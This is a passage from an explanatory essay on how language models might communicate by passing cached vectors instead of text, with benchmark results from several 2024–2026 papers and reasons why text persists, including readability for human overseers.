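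These experiments used small networks that, unlike today's models, started without a language. In December 2024 Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef reported a similar game with large language models. The models began with made-up words with no internal structure. As they used the words and passed them on to new models, the vocabulary gained some structure and became easier to learn, though one word sometimes ended up with several meanings.

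Networks that start with English can also drift away from it. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two networks to negotiate in English. When both learned from rewards at the same time, their messages stopped resembling human language, so the researchers held one fixed while the other learned.

### Passing vectors between language models

A language model can communicate without inventing symbols if it can send its vectors directly to another model. If the second model can use the first model's cached keys and values for a text, it can attend to that text as though it had read the text itself.

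Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected pairs of different models through a small trained network called a fuser. Both models read the question. At each layer, the fuser *F* takes the receiver's cache *C* and the sender's cache *S*, and replaces the receiver's cache with

*C* + *F*(*C*, *S*)

A gate can turn off the transfer at any layer, and the two models' weights never change. The table gives the average accuracy of a receiver with 0.6 billion parameters on four multiple-choice tests. The other model had 0.5 billion.

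| What the receiver had | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.0% |
| Extra training, no partner | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Cache from the other model | 48.0% |

On one of the tests, a question took 1.6 seconds with text and 0.45 seconds with the cache, because with the cache the sender did not have to write a message of about 80 tokens. With three senders, the average speedup over text ranged from 1.5 to 14 times. The largest speedup came with a model that often ignored its instructions and wrote very long messages.

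Most of the accuracy gain probably came from the fuser's training and the extra computation. The receiver gained 11 points with the other model's cache, but it also gained 9.5 with a cache from a copy of itself, which had no information the receiver lacked. The text method, by contrast, used only prompts and no training.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that needs no training. One version uses the same model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Each agent takes up to 80 steps without writing text, feeding its last vector back in as Coconut does. A fixed matrix converts the vector into a form that the first layer can take as input. The agent then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text.

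On average, this chain was 2.8% more accurate than the same agents exchanging text, and a version in which specialists report to a summariser was 4.6% more accurate. Both were at least four times as fast, and they used 71% and 84% fewer tokens. (The 14.6% gain that the paper advertises is over a single model.) With an eight-billion-parameter model, the chain got these results on a 2024 school mathematics competition:

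| | Correct | Tokens written | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 50.0% | 12,891 | 421 |
| Four agents using text | 53.3% | 38,596 | 2,808 |
| LatentMAS | 56.7% | 8,953 | 688 |

The competition has 30 problems, so LatentMAS's lead over the text agents is one problem. It is much faster than they are, but slower than a single model. The solver wrote almost 9,000 tokens, while the whole team took at most a few hundred silent steps, so much of the reasoning still took place in words. Zou and colleagues calculate that vectors could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text for a model of this size, far more than the savings they measured.

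All the agents in LatentMAS are the same model, and a Cache-to-Cache receiver is always given the question directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both conditions in *See What I See, Know What I Think*. They trained an adapter to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have produced from the same text, then trained it further to produce good answers. When only the sender was given the question, Cache-to-Cache solved at most 3% of MATH-500 problems, while the new method solved between 64% and 82%, depending on the models.

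With an eight-billion-parameter sender and a receiver half that size, the new method solved 81.6% of the mathematics problems. When the models communicated in text and both had read the question, they solved 63.2% and used about five times as much computation. But the adapter had been trained on similar mathematics problems. When both models had read the question, text did better on a test of general knowledge and in most comparisons on medical questions, neither of which was in the adapter's training.

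Chen and colleagues also had two agents each read a document before anyone asked a question. A third agent then answered questions using their caches and some irrelevant documents of its own. In one setup it answered 56% of the questions exactly right, compared with 24% when the others forwarded their documents as text. A single model that had all the documents got 36%. The caches can't contain more evidence than the documents they came from, so the adapter's training on this task probably explains much of the difference.

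These systems do less computation but send more data. The cache of Qwen3-4B, one of the models in these experiments, takes about 1.2 million bits per token, while the token itself takes about 17. A 1,000-token message therefore takes about two kilobytes as tokens and 147 megabytes as a cache. The difference may not matter inside one data centre, but it would on a slow link.

Researchers are trying to shrink the cache that models send each other. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes KITE, a system that sends the cache from a single layer. *KVMARK* (2026) cites another method that keeps 10% to 20% of the positions. But even one layer of Qwen3-4B's cache is almost 2,000 times as large as the corresponding tokens.

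### Why agents still mostly exchange text

Most agents in use still send each other text. Two widely known standards for connecting them to tools and to each other, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, rely on it. Some of the reasons for using text would still apply if people were no longer involved.

People can read text to find out why a team of agents went wrong, which is a reason for agents to communicate in text as long as people are reading it. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts its vectors into words, but a translation may leave out what mattered, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added numbers did.

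Machines might still need to check what other machines tell them. A machine that receives the sentence "The bridge is closed" can record who sent it and treat it as a conjecture, as Turing planned for his child machine. A cache affects the receiver's reasoning as soon as the receiver attends to it, without first giving the receiver a claim to accept or reject. Fu and colleagues found that a sender's mistaken understanding sometimes misled the receiver into a wrong answer. Text can mislead too, but it is easier to quote, compare with other sources and reject. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to protect against a different danger, that someone might alter a cache on its way between agents.

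Stored text also remains useful when the machine changes. A cache can be used only by the model that produced it, or by one with a suitable adapter, so retraining a model can make its old caches useless. Its written notes would still be readable. Even a machine with no one to talk to would have this problem with caches if it kept redesigning itself, as Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to do. It could keep the original data and reprocess it, but it would need a lasting format for its own conclusions.

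Discrete messages survive copying, but a computer can copy a cache as exactly as a sentence. Errors arise when each machine converts the cache's vectors into its own format before passing them on. If each conversion lost 5% of the remaining content, about 60% would be left after ten. A machine can pass on a sentence word for word, and the next machine recovers exactly the same tokens, which is Good's regeneration again. This advantage doesn't depend on people, but logical formulas or numbered propositions would have it too.

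The strongest practical reason for using text is that models from different makers already share it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a system that avoids incompatible caches by using the same model for every agent. Chen's method needs a separate adapter for each direction between each pair of models, so ten models would need 90 adapters, and replacing one model would mean training 18 new ones. If the models belonged to different companies, both companies would also have to give outsiders access to their models' internals. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 vector methods, concludes that vectors suit closely connected agents whose messages no user needs to see, while text is better between organisations or where people need to supervise.

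Even without people involved, machines of different designs would need a common standard, though it wouldn't have to be a natural language. They could use a shared vector format, so that each machine needed only one adapter for sending and one for receiving. Ten machines would need 20 adapters, instead of 90 if each pair needed one for each direction. But someone would have to design the format and keep it stable as the machines changed, while every model trained on human text can already read English. A natural language would therefore probably last longest between machines that have never dealt with each other, and copies of the same machine would have much less use for it.
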